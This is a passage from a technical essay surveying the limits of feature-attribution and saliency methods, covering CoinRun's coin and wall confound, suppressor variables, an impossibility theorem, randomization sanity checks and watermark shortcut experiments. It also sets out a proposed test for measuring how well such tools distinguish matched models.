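Researchers often score features inside the network instead of the inputs, as Hilton's team did. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit $h$ and outputs $10h$. The unit might respond to coins, to walls, to a coin next to a wall, or to either object. With a reference activation of zero, its score is 10 in every case. The images that activate it most strongly all show a coin beside a wall, so a person could reasonably label the unit "Coin".

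Switching from conditional to interventional scores does not help here, because there is only one feature to score, and its score is correct but its label is wrong. Hilton suspected a similar mistake in his own network, where the coin direction may have detected coins only in their usual surroundings.

Joshi and colleagues describe such cases with two terms from causal inference. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. A quantity is identifiable, roughly speaking, if all the hypotheses in a class give it the same value. The response of $h$ to a coin beside a wall is identifiable from the training levels, but its response to a coin alone is not, because the hypotheses give different values for it.

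They illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell which is which by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet will show it. They also give an example from language models. One kind of sparse autoencoder learns from pairs of texts and provably recovers concepts that vary between the texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, however, it cannot recover either one separately.

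### A coin that only signals the end

Even if the model really is $10c$ and interventional Shapley values correctly give the coin the whole score, that would not show that the agent's objective is to collect coins.

Training could produce the same function whether it rewarded collecting the coin or reaching the end wall, because the two events coincide in every training level. If the reward was for reaching the wall, the network would use coins only as a landmark for finding it.

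Painting a coin into an image would raise the estimate to 10 under both rewards. This would be a sensible prediction if the agent is rewarded for coins, but an error about how close the end is if the agent is rewarded for reaching the end. Because the estimate is the same either way, even complete knowledge of the function $f$ would not show which it is.

Attribution to the policy has a similar weakness. If a policy moves right more often when a coin appears on the right, the agent could be heading for the coin or for the wall behind it.

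### Features that carry no information about the answer

So far, the worry has been about features that predict the answer. A model can also depend on a feature that does not predict it at all. The standard example goes back to work by Stefan Haufe and colleagues in 2014. Let $y$ be the answer and $d$ an unrelated disturbance, and let the two inputs be

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

In the game, $x_1$ might be the brightness of the place where the coin would be, and $d$ the general lighting of the level. The input $x_2$ is useless by itself, since $d$ has nothing to do with $y$. But the best linear model gives it a weight as large as that of $x_1$, with the opposite sign:

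$$1 \cdot x_1 - 1 \cdot x_2 = y + d - d = y.$$

A feature like $x_2$ is a suppressor, because it helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature. When $y = 1$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are 3 and 2. If $y$ and $d$ both average zero over the data, interventional Shapley values score these inputs 3 and −2. If $x_2$ were recorded as $d/2$ instead, its weight would have to be −2, and a reader who compared weights would think it twice as important as $x_1$.

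*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker might indicate a disease perfectly except that its normal level differs between men and women. A model could subtract the normal level for the patient's sex and diagnose more accurately, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who saw that sex had a high attribution score might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

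One study tested many attribution methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and an unrelated disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. The study trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how well each method's scores separated pixels related to the class from the others. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and two methods that shuffle a feature's values each reached a median AUC of only about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Some methods scored the upper right corner much higher than the lower left, even though only the lower left contained signal.

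*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores in a two-feature problem. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a non-zero score, while some other methods give it zero. One of these, the linear activation pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, the output is $y$, so the suppressor's score is $\mathrm{Cov}(d, y) = 0$.

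The model relies on $x_2$ in the sense used here, because its output changes when $x_2$ changes and $x_1$ stays fixed. The non-zero scores are correct as evidence of that reliance, but it is an error to conclude from them that $x_2$ is a sign of $y$. Someone who found a high score on the corner of an X-ray could not tell from the score whether the model used the corner as a proxy for disease or as a measure of exposure. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods that credit suppressors cannot answer questions about confounding, where a hidden common cause makes two things vary together.

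Switching to covariance solves this problem but no longer distinguishes the coin from the wall. For $10c$, the covariance of the output with the coin is $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$. Its covariance with the wall is also 2.5, because the wall is always equal to the coin. Both covariances are also 2.5 for $10w$ and $5c+5w$.

### An impossibility theorem

The examples so far involve a handful of simple models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input $x$ and its average output over a reference distribution $\mu$:

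$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values have both properties, which many users see as signs of a good method.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. For example, the output might stay flat or it might rise. The user sees only the scores at that one input. Let the specificity be the lowest chance of a right decision over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and the sensitivity the lowest chance over all models for which the second is true. Then

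$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the scores and guesses at random can already reach equality, so in the worst case the scores are worth nothing.

The result needs two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary within a range around its current value, and the reference distribution must put some weight outside the stretch the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

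A single feature is enough to show why the theorem holds. Let $x$ be how brightly the game draws the coin, with 0 for invisible and 1 for normal, and use $x = 0$ as the reference. Consider two models:

- one rises from 0 to 10 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.8, and then stays at 10;
- the other rises from 0 to 6 over the same stretch, and then climbs steeply, passing 10 at $x = 1$.

Near $x = 1$, small changes in brightness don't affect one model's output but strongly affect the other's. Both models still score 10, because completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. A third model that outputs 10 at every brightness behaves exactly like the first near $x = 1$ but scores 0.

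The full proof works the same way. Linearity lets it treat one feature at a time. Completeness makes the score depend on the model's average over the reference distribution, and changing the model far from the input can give that average any value. So for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that has both.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes perfectly. The proof also does not cover conditional Shapley values, but the coin and wall example shows that those can fail.

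The theorem is also about the worst case. A particular training procedure might never produce the pairs of models that the proof constructs, and someone who knew this could learn something from the scores. A tool may therefore still be able to distinguish the models in a particular matched set, but someone has to test it on those models to find out.

The available tests suggest that the worst case matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They then used attribution scores to guess whether the output was sensitive to a feature and whether raising the feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and an averaged form of gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on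 images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so these results are less informative about whole objects such as a coin or a hospital marker.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the question they want to answer and evaluate the model on inputs relevant to it. For the coin and the wall, this takes two evaluations, one with each object alone. These give $a$ and $b$ separately, whereas interventional Shapley values give only their difference.

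For features that vary continuously, they give a guarantee. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature. To find out whether it ever moves by $\varepsilon$ or more within a distance $\delta$, one can try $n$ random values in that range. This test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

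With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five tries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may need to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the same precision takes about 20,000 evaluations.

This is a good answer to questions about reliance. For questions about objectives, it works only if the experimenter observes what the agent does in situations where the candidate objectives call for different actions. Evaluating the value function on a coin alone would give 10 both for an agent that seeks coins and for one that uses them as a signpost. Moving the coin in CoinRun was the right kind of direct query, but it could distinguish only between objectives that called for different actions once the coin moved, so Koch and Langosco's team also needed the wall that the agent could pass through.

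### Stating causal assumptions

Another reply is that attribution scores become meaningful once the user specifies the causal relations among the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes this approach. It replaces the absent feature with the values it would take if someone intervened in the world to set the known feature to its observed value. The scores then depend on the assumed causal structure, even when the model and input stay the same.

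For the model $10c$, the causal scores depend on how the software that builds levels places the coin and the wall. If it decides on both together, they have a common cause, and setting one does not change the other. The causal scores are then 5 for the coin and 0 for the wall, the same as the interventional scores. If the software instead places a wall and the wall's presence triggers a coin, setting the wall to 1 also produces a coin. Then $v(\{w\})$ is 10, and the coin and the wall each score 2.5. Both sets of scores are correct, but the wall's 2.5 measures its influence through the coin, because the model does not respond to the wall itself.

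Joshi and colleagues similarly ask language model researchers to state the quantity they want to estimate, the changes they allow themselves to make, and the set of explanations their evidence cannot separate. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as saying more than the method supported. They attribute this partly to unsettled terms such as "encodes", which has no agreed causal meaning.

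Stating assumptions shows what information is missing but does not supply it. For CoinRun, it would help to know how often the agent goes to the coin when the coin is away from the end of the level. The training levels contain no information about this, whatever causal diagram someone draws for them. An assumption could fill the gap only by ruling out one of the objectives in advance, and that would assume the answer to the question being asked.

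### Building the attribution into training

The third reply is to train models differently, so that the attributions are valid from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. The model learns during training to fill in hidden words, so hiding a word to measure its effect no longer produces an unfamiliar kind of input.

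Steerling-8B also has a layer of concepts between the main network and the output. The designers used an automatic system to label the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The score $\ell_y$ of an output word $y$ is an exact sum of the contributions of the concepts and a remainder:

$$\ell_y = \sum_{k} \phi_k(y) + \rho(y).$$

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

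- the attributed variables take part in computing the output;
- the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance;
- training has prepared the model for those interventions;
- the human descriptions of the variables are accurate;
- the variables account for at least a stated share of the output, with the rest reported openly.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the constraints did not make it useless.

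The method deals well with the objection about impossible inputs, but it does not separate features that always occur together. Suppose someone trained a value function for the game with random hiding. When either the coin or the wall was hidden and the other was visible, the right answer would still be 10, because the hidden object was really there. A model that learned this perfectly would output 10 after someone covered either object, so both would get a score of $10 - 10 = 0$. The scores would be valid, but they would not show what the model outputs for a coin with visibly no wall beside it. Hiding the wall only makes its presence unknown, and the training levels never showed a coin where the wall was known to be missing.

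The concept layer has a related problem, which Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage. A variable labelled "sports" might also contain information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the label would be incomplete. In the game, a variable trained to match the label "coin" could respond to the wall instead and still match the label in every training image.

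Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee covers only specified questions about attribution, not the whole network. This limitation matters when identifying an agent's objective, even if every label is accurate. An agent built this way might have an exact decomposition for each action, in which "coin" contributes heavily whenever a coin is in view. Another agent that used coins to find the end of the level could have the same decompositions throughout training.

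## Do attribution maps change when the model has learned something different?

Nobody knows in advance what the thousands of scores in a photograph's attribution map should be, but we can still test whether the map changes when the network does. The least demanding test compares the maps from a trained network and one with random weights. If both networks give the same map of an image, the map contains no information about what the trained network learned.

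### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

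Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, which produces sharper pictures. Its maps can still look convincing, but so can the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a network. The team found the maps and the edge detector's output strikingly similar.

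The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomized several blocks of the network, but the signs of its scores were scrambled almost as soon as randomization began. The outline survived because each score is an average slope multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$, which is the pixel's brightness when the reference is black. Bright shapes therefore remain visible whatever the slopes are.

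Yona and Greenfeld criticised the weight test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) because its result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, in which case their maps should look similar. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network.

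Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of random dots gets an excellent score on the randomization test because it resembles no other map. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random, because those layers cannot use anything the lower layers have already filtered out, such as a lake in the background. When they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better than gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomization test.

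### Why passing is not enough

A trained network and a random one differ in almost every way, so a method can pass the randomization test and still fail to distinguish two trained networks that rely on different features.

Conditional Shapley values, for example, are the same for the coin model $10c$ and the wall model $10w$. We can add a third input $e$, which is 1 when an enemy is in view, half the time and independently of the other two. Neither model uses it, so when all three objects are in view, the coin and the wall still score 2.5 each and the enemy scores 0. Replacing the weights with arbitrary ones, as in $3c - w + 4e$, changes the scores to 0.5, 0.5 and 2. This change is large enough for the method to pass the test, even though it gives the coin model and the wall model the same scores.

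Some researchers infer more than this from a passed randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot after randomization and treats this as a sign that they highlight what the model sees.

Yona and Greenfeld also ran an experiment closer to what is needed. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added. Both were 99% accurate, and in the example maps each network's attribution fell on the object it was trained to identify. But the digit and the added shape varied independently, and the networks were trained on different tasks, so they were not matched models.

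### A watermark on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Benedict Clark and colleagues gave networks the same job and varied only how useful a proxy was. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and used a translucent logo as a watermark to make three versions of the collection:

- in the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark;
- in the balanced version, half of the images of each animal have it;
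- in the unmarked version, no image has it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points for each split. The table gives the average AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on class-linked images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on unmarked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked images | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced images | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
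| Unmarked images | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The class-linked networks' AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, so they did rely on the watermark. They also used the animals themselves, because a rule based only on the watermark would have an AUC of 0.80 on class-linked images and 0.5 on balanced ones.

The team then made maps of the same test images with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation), and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, two variants of LRP that treat negative contributions differently. To summarise a map, they compared the average score in the watermark area with the average over the whole image. If $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $D$ the number of pixels in the image and $|a_i|$ the absolute score of pixel $i$, the relative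 importance of the watermark area is

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}.$$

A value of 1 means that pixels in this area score no higher than average. For cat photographs without the watermark, the averages were between 0.99 and 1.24. The next table shows the results for the same photographs with the watermark.

| Method | Class-linked networks | Balanced networks | Unmarked networks |
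|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector (uses no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The balanced networks gave the watermark attribution values similar to those from the class-linked networks, and the highest values came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Someone who saw only the class-linked networks' maps would therefore wrongly think that attribution had exposed the shortcut. A reader who took a bright watermark as a sign of a learned shortcut would have suspected the wrong networks. Placing the watermark at random positions gave much the same result.

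Clark's team found that the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. The difference between class-linked and balanced training explained only 2% or 3%. With the unmarked networks included, the training condition explained 8% to 31%, but the watermark had higher relative importance in those networks than in the others.

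The 3% figure makes the methods look somewhat worse than they are. It is a share of the variation across all test images, half of which had no watermark, and most of that variation is between the two halves. Among watermarked cats alone, the paper's averages and standard errors imply that whether training was class-linked or balanced explains about 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. These shares are still small, and they describe scores averaged over five networks, so they do not show how well anyone could classify a single network from its maps.

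### Brightness and edges

The edge detector gave the watermark about as much importance as integrated gradients did for the balanced networks. To test whether the attribution methods were responding to edges or brightness, Clark's team stored the images with inverted pixel values, so that 1 stood for the darkest colour and 0 for the brightest. This left the pictures and their edges unchanged, and networks trained on the inverted values were about as accurate.

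LRP-αβ and deconvolution still gave the watermark extra importance. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of that area. The same happened with integrated gradients for the class-linked and balanced networks.

The choice of reference can explain much of this reversal. A watermark pixel with a brightness of 0.9 is 0.9 away from a reference of zero. When the numbers are inverted, its value is 0.1, so the same slope would give it a ninth of the score. In effect, the method compares the watermark with black in one case and with white in the other. Both comparisons are legitimate, but whether a network has learned a shortcut should not depend on how the software stores brightness.

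A second experiment used brightness as the proxy. The team trained networks to separate animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal images and lightening half of the vehicle images. These networks relied on the proxy more heavily. Their AUC was 0.968 on images where brightness predicted the class and 0.643 on images where it did not. The team then measured the share of attribution that went to the lightness channel rather than to hue or saturation. For four of the five methods, this share depended mainly on how bright the test image was and differed little between training conditions.

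Deconvolution was the exception. It gave extra importance to lightness in darkened and lightened images only when the network had learned from data in which lightness was linked to class. A useful method should behave this way, but deconvolution had done no better than the others with watermarks.

### How far the result reaches

The analysis used absolute scores, which may have hidden a real difference. The watermark is evidence for "dog" in the class-linked network's training data but not in the balanced network's, so the signs of the scores might have distinguished the two networks better. In the randomization tests, the signs also changed long before the general appearance of the maps did.

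The networks in the brightness experiment relied on brightness much more than the class-linked networks relied on the watermark, yet most of the methods still followed the test image. This counts against the objection that the maps would have changed more if the class-linked networks had relied more on the watermark.

The high scores for the unmarked networks are less clearly errors. Their AUC fell from 0.898 on unmarked images to 0.871 on balanced ones, so an unfamiliar watermark did affect their outputs. The scores may correctly reflect that effect, and mislead only if read as evidence of what the networks learned in training. A balanced network may likewise use the watermark as a suppressor, to recover the part of the picture underneath.

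The team used the software's default settings and one simple type of network. They argue that tuning a method to find a known watermark would not help someone who does not know what to look for. A more important limitation is that all five methods pass signals backwards through the network, and none measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered.

### The photographer's tag on the horses

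Clark's team designed the watermark experiment to re-examine the 2019 case in which an LRP map highlighted a photographer's watermark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs to recognize 20 kinds of object. The watermark was a copyright tag at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse pictures, and nobody had noticed it in years of using the collection.

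To check what the map suggested, they edited the pictures. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the answer changed from car to horse. Even without the map, these edits would be good evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, so the finding about this classifier stands.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) suggests that in extreme cases an explanation of a single test image can reveal this kind of misbehaviour. The result in *Feature salience* weakens that general lesson. In the cat and dog experiment, a single map of a watermarked image would have looked suspicious whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

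The original study contains some evidence that LRP can distinguish between models. Lapuschkin's team also tested a neural network on the horse pictures. The network's map was brightest over the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected its output. The tag was equally visible in both models' inputs, so visibility alone cannot explain why only one map highlighted it.

This is a weak comparison, however, because the model that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. This older design summarises small patches of the image statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. The two models also required different LRP rules. Clark's team chose the LRP-αβ settings used for the neural network, whose map had not highlighted the tag.

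Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped all the maps by similarity. One group of aeroplane maps from the neural network had high scores at the borders, where software had added padding to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue sky with few edges, so the high scores there are hard to dismiss as a response to a conspicuous object.

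### A signal that appears only in testing

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, examined a proxy that the network could not have learned. They trained networks normally and added a feature only at test time, tied to the network's own output $M(x)$:

$$\tilde{x} = \psi\, M(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\psi$ sets the strength of the link and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In their image experiment, the added feature was a bright pixel in the top left corner of every image labelled 1. Example maps show several methods shifting attribution from the shape in the image to this pixel. They call this explanatory inversion, meaning that the method rationalises the output after the fact instead of tracing how the input led to it.

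To measure it, they combine two quantities. $R$ is the correlation between changes in a feature's score and changes in the output when that feature is altered. $F$ reflects how well the scores match the effect of covering each feature. The inversion score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}},$$

with 0 as the best value and 1 as the worst. It is odd to penalise a high $R$, since scores that change along with the output are what one would expect if they measure the effect of a feature. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, and in one place it associates a high $R$ with less inversion.

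The inversion explanation is also doubtful. Integrated gradients and occlusion compute a map from one image and the network, without access to the other test images. A bright pixel that appeared at random would get the same score in that image, so the pixel's link to the label across the test set cannot be the cause. More likely, the pixel scores highly because it is bright or because an unfamiliar pixel changes the output. Tan and colleagues assume that the added feature does not affect predictions, but the unmarked cat and dog networks show that it can. Their remedy, which checks how stable each score is under small changes to the input, reduced inversion by only 1.8% on average.

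### Experiments in which the maps followed training

There seems to be no published reply to *Feature salience* yet, but other experiments have found maps that changed with what networks had learned. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated six sets of artificial images of 82 kinds of German traffic sign. Three sets placed each sign in its most likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other three used random backgrounds. The sets also differed in how much the camera angle varied. The team trained three types of network on each set and measured what share of the attribution fell on the sign, using the same test images throughout.

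Networks trained with informative backgrounds usually had a smaller share of attribution on the sign, in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and seven of nine with Grad-CAM. But the SHAP differences were at most 0.026, on shares between 0.62 and 0.74. Training on signs of a single shape, such as circles, raised the share by 0.027 to 0.080. A network that has to distinguish circles from triangles probably needs to use the sign's outline against the background, so attribution outside the sign can have a harmless cause.

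The networks relied very little on the background. Their accuracy was above 99% and fell by about 0.1 percentage points or less when the backgrounds were made random. A good method should therefore have produced only a small difference, and the study does not show how the maps would respond to a strong shortcut. It also used maps from only one network of each type per set, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the effect.

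In *Global Saliency* (2019), the proxy was ink on photographs of skin lesions. Summed over many images, attribution to the ink was lower when the network was trained on a sample in which ink no longer predicted the diagnosis. Because the network might still have relied on ink without the maps showing it, the researchers also removed the lesions from the images, and the results agreed with the maps.

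Two further experiments used maps made by altering the image and recording the effect. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019) tied one background texture to one handwritten digit during training. A map based on altering the background detected this link precisely, and the other methods in the comparison did not. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes a detector deliberately trained to associate a coloured marker with stop signs. In one picture with a marker, the detector found a real stop sign and also mistook a blue sign for one. The map for the mistake highlighted the marker, but the map for the real stop sign did not. Both maps came from the same picture, so the marker's brightness cannot explain the difference. These are small demonstrations, but they suggest that the results for Clark's five methods may not extend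 to methods that alter the image.

Altering an image is also of limited use when the proxy is missing from it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch added to the training pictures of sheep. It often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows, and a Grad-CAM map of such a picture could not highlight the missing patch. The researchers traced the error by finding the training images that had most influenced the answer. The most influential was a picture of a sheep with the red patch, and a map of that picture showed that the patch accounted for most of its influence.

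## How can a tool's power to tell two models apart be measured?

To work out how often someone with one map from one network would judge that network correctly, we need two rates: how often the tool gives a certain result for models that learned one feature, and how often it gives that result for models that learned the other. The averages in *Feature salience* do not provide these rates.

### Why one rate is not enough

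Suppose a tool highlights the coin in 90% of game agents that have learned to value the coin. This sounds good, but suppose it also highlights the coin in 80% of agents that have learned to value the end wall. If both kinds of agent are equally common, the chance that an agent with a highlighted coin really values the coin is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53.$$

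The map raises the estimate from 50% to 53%. If the tool highlighted the coin in only 10% of the wall-learners, the same calculation would give 90%.

The ratio of the two rates determines how much the result should change the odds. It is 1.125 for the poor tool and 9 for the good one. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, so the prior also matters. If only one agent in ten learned to value the coin, the good tool's highlight raises the chance that an agent values it to just 50%.

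More maps of the same agent may not help. Twenty independent highlights from the poor tool would multiply the odds by about 10, but maps of one agent are rarely independent. For example, a tool that highlights coins because they are bright will do so in every image.

Testing fewer models makes the estimates of these rates less precise. With 100 models of each kind, the gap between 90% and 80% is only about twice its standard error. With five models, a tool that gave the right result every time could still have a true rate as low as 55%.

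### The test step by step

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that their worst-case bound also covers the question of whether changing a feature affects the output at all, so for methods such as integrated gradients only a test can show whether the two rates differ. A full test has six steps:

1. Name the intended feature and the proxy, and decide in advance which output from the tool will count as a warning.
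2. Train two groups of matched models from many random seeds. For one group, make the proxy predict the answer in the training data. For the other, let the proxy appear equally often but at random.
3. Change only the proxy in some test inputs and record the answers, to confirm that the first group relies on it and the second does not.
4. Run the tool on every model, using the same inputs with and without the proxy.
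5. Compare the difference between the groups with the differences among models in the same group, which come from the seed alone.
6. Report the hit rate (the share of reliant models that get a warning) and the false-alarm rate (the share of the other models that get one). Use models that played no part in setting the threshold for a warning.

The random appearances in step 2 matter because unfamiliar things can attract attribution, as the watermark did in the cat and dog experiment. Researchers have also run such tests on language models with planted objectives.

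### Planting a proxy does not guarantee reliance

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) shows why step 3 is needed. There, the background of each training picture indicated whether it showed a dog or a bird. The attribution maps emphasised the background, so they appeared to succeed. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). Their network was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both, so a map that highlighted only the background would have been incomplete.

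Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by spoiling the original labels. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then alter the images to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image that is now positive. Without the watermark, no network can have an expected accuracy above

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$ this limit is 50%, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

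In one study, researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of bird, using a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue as the planted signal. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and in these, nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the altered region. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of the attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. SHAP's results also depended heavily on the type of signal.

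The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can legitimately answer "negative" because a watermark is missing, so the researchers also counted attribution to the empty place where it would have been. Someone who looks only for visible objects in a map could miss that the network relies on a watermark's absence.

The experiment gives good evidence about missed reliance but little about false alarms, because it has no matched group of networks that received the same signal but did not use it.

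### Three measures for X-rays and dogs

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared both kinds of network on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. The planted signal was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

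To check reliance, they added the signal to images that a network had not assigned to the linked class. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the network's answer for image $x$, $x^{c}$ the same image with signal $c$ added, and $j$ the linked class. The spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(\hat{y}(x^{c}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big).$$

A network counted as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. These thresholds give two clearly different groups but leave out networks that rely moderately on a proxy.

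The next step was to compare attribution maps. Let $E_R$ and $E_N$ be the maps from a reliant and a normal network, and let $m$ be an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. $S$ is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The three measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{K-SSD} &= S\big(E_R(x^{c}),\, m\big),\\
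\text{CCM} &= S\big(E_R(x),\, E_N(x)\big),\\
\text{FAM} &= S\big(E_N(x^{c}),\, E_R(x^{c})\big).
\end{aligned}$$

- K-SSD, the known spurious signal detection measure, is high if the reliant network's map picks out the signal.
- CCM, the cause-for-concern measure, uses images without the signal, as if nobody knew to look for it. A high value means that the two networks' maps look alike, so the reliant network would raise no suspicion.
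- FAM, the false alarm measure, is high if the normal network's map of an image with the signal resembles the reliant network's map.

FAM-GT, a variant of the last measure, compares the normal network's map with the ideal map $m$. The table shows the averages for plain gradients.

| Task and signal | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, tag | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Knee, tag | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
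| Dogs, tag | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Hand, blur | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 | not reported |
| Knee, blur | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 | not reported |
| Dogs, blur | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.55 | not reported |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can confirm a network's reliance on a visible signal that the user already suspects. They also conclude that the maps do poorly when the signal is blur, fail to reveal an unknown signal, and often indicate reliance on the signal in networks that ignore it.

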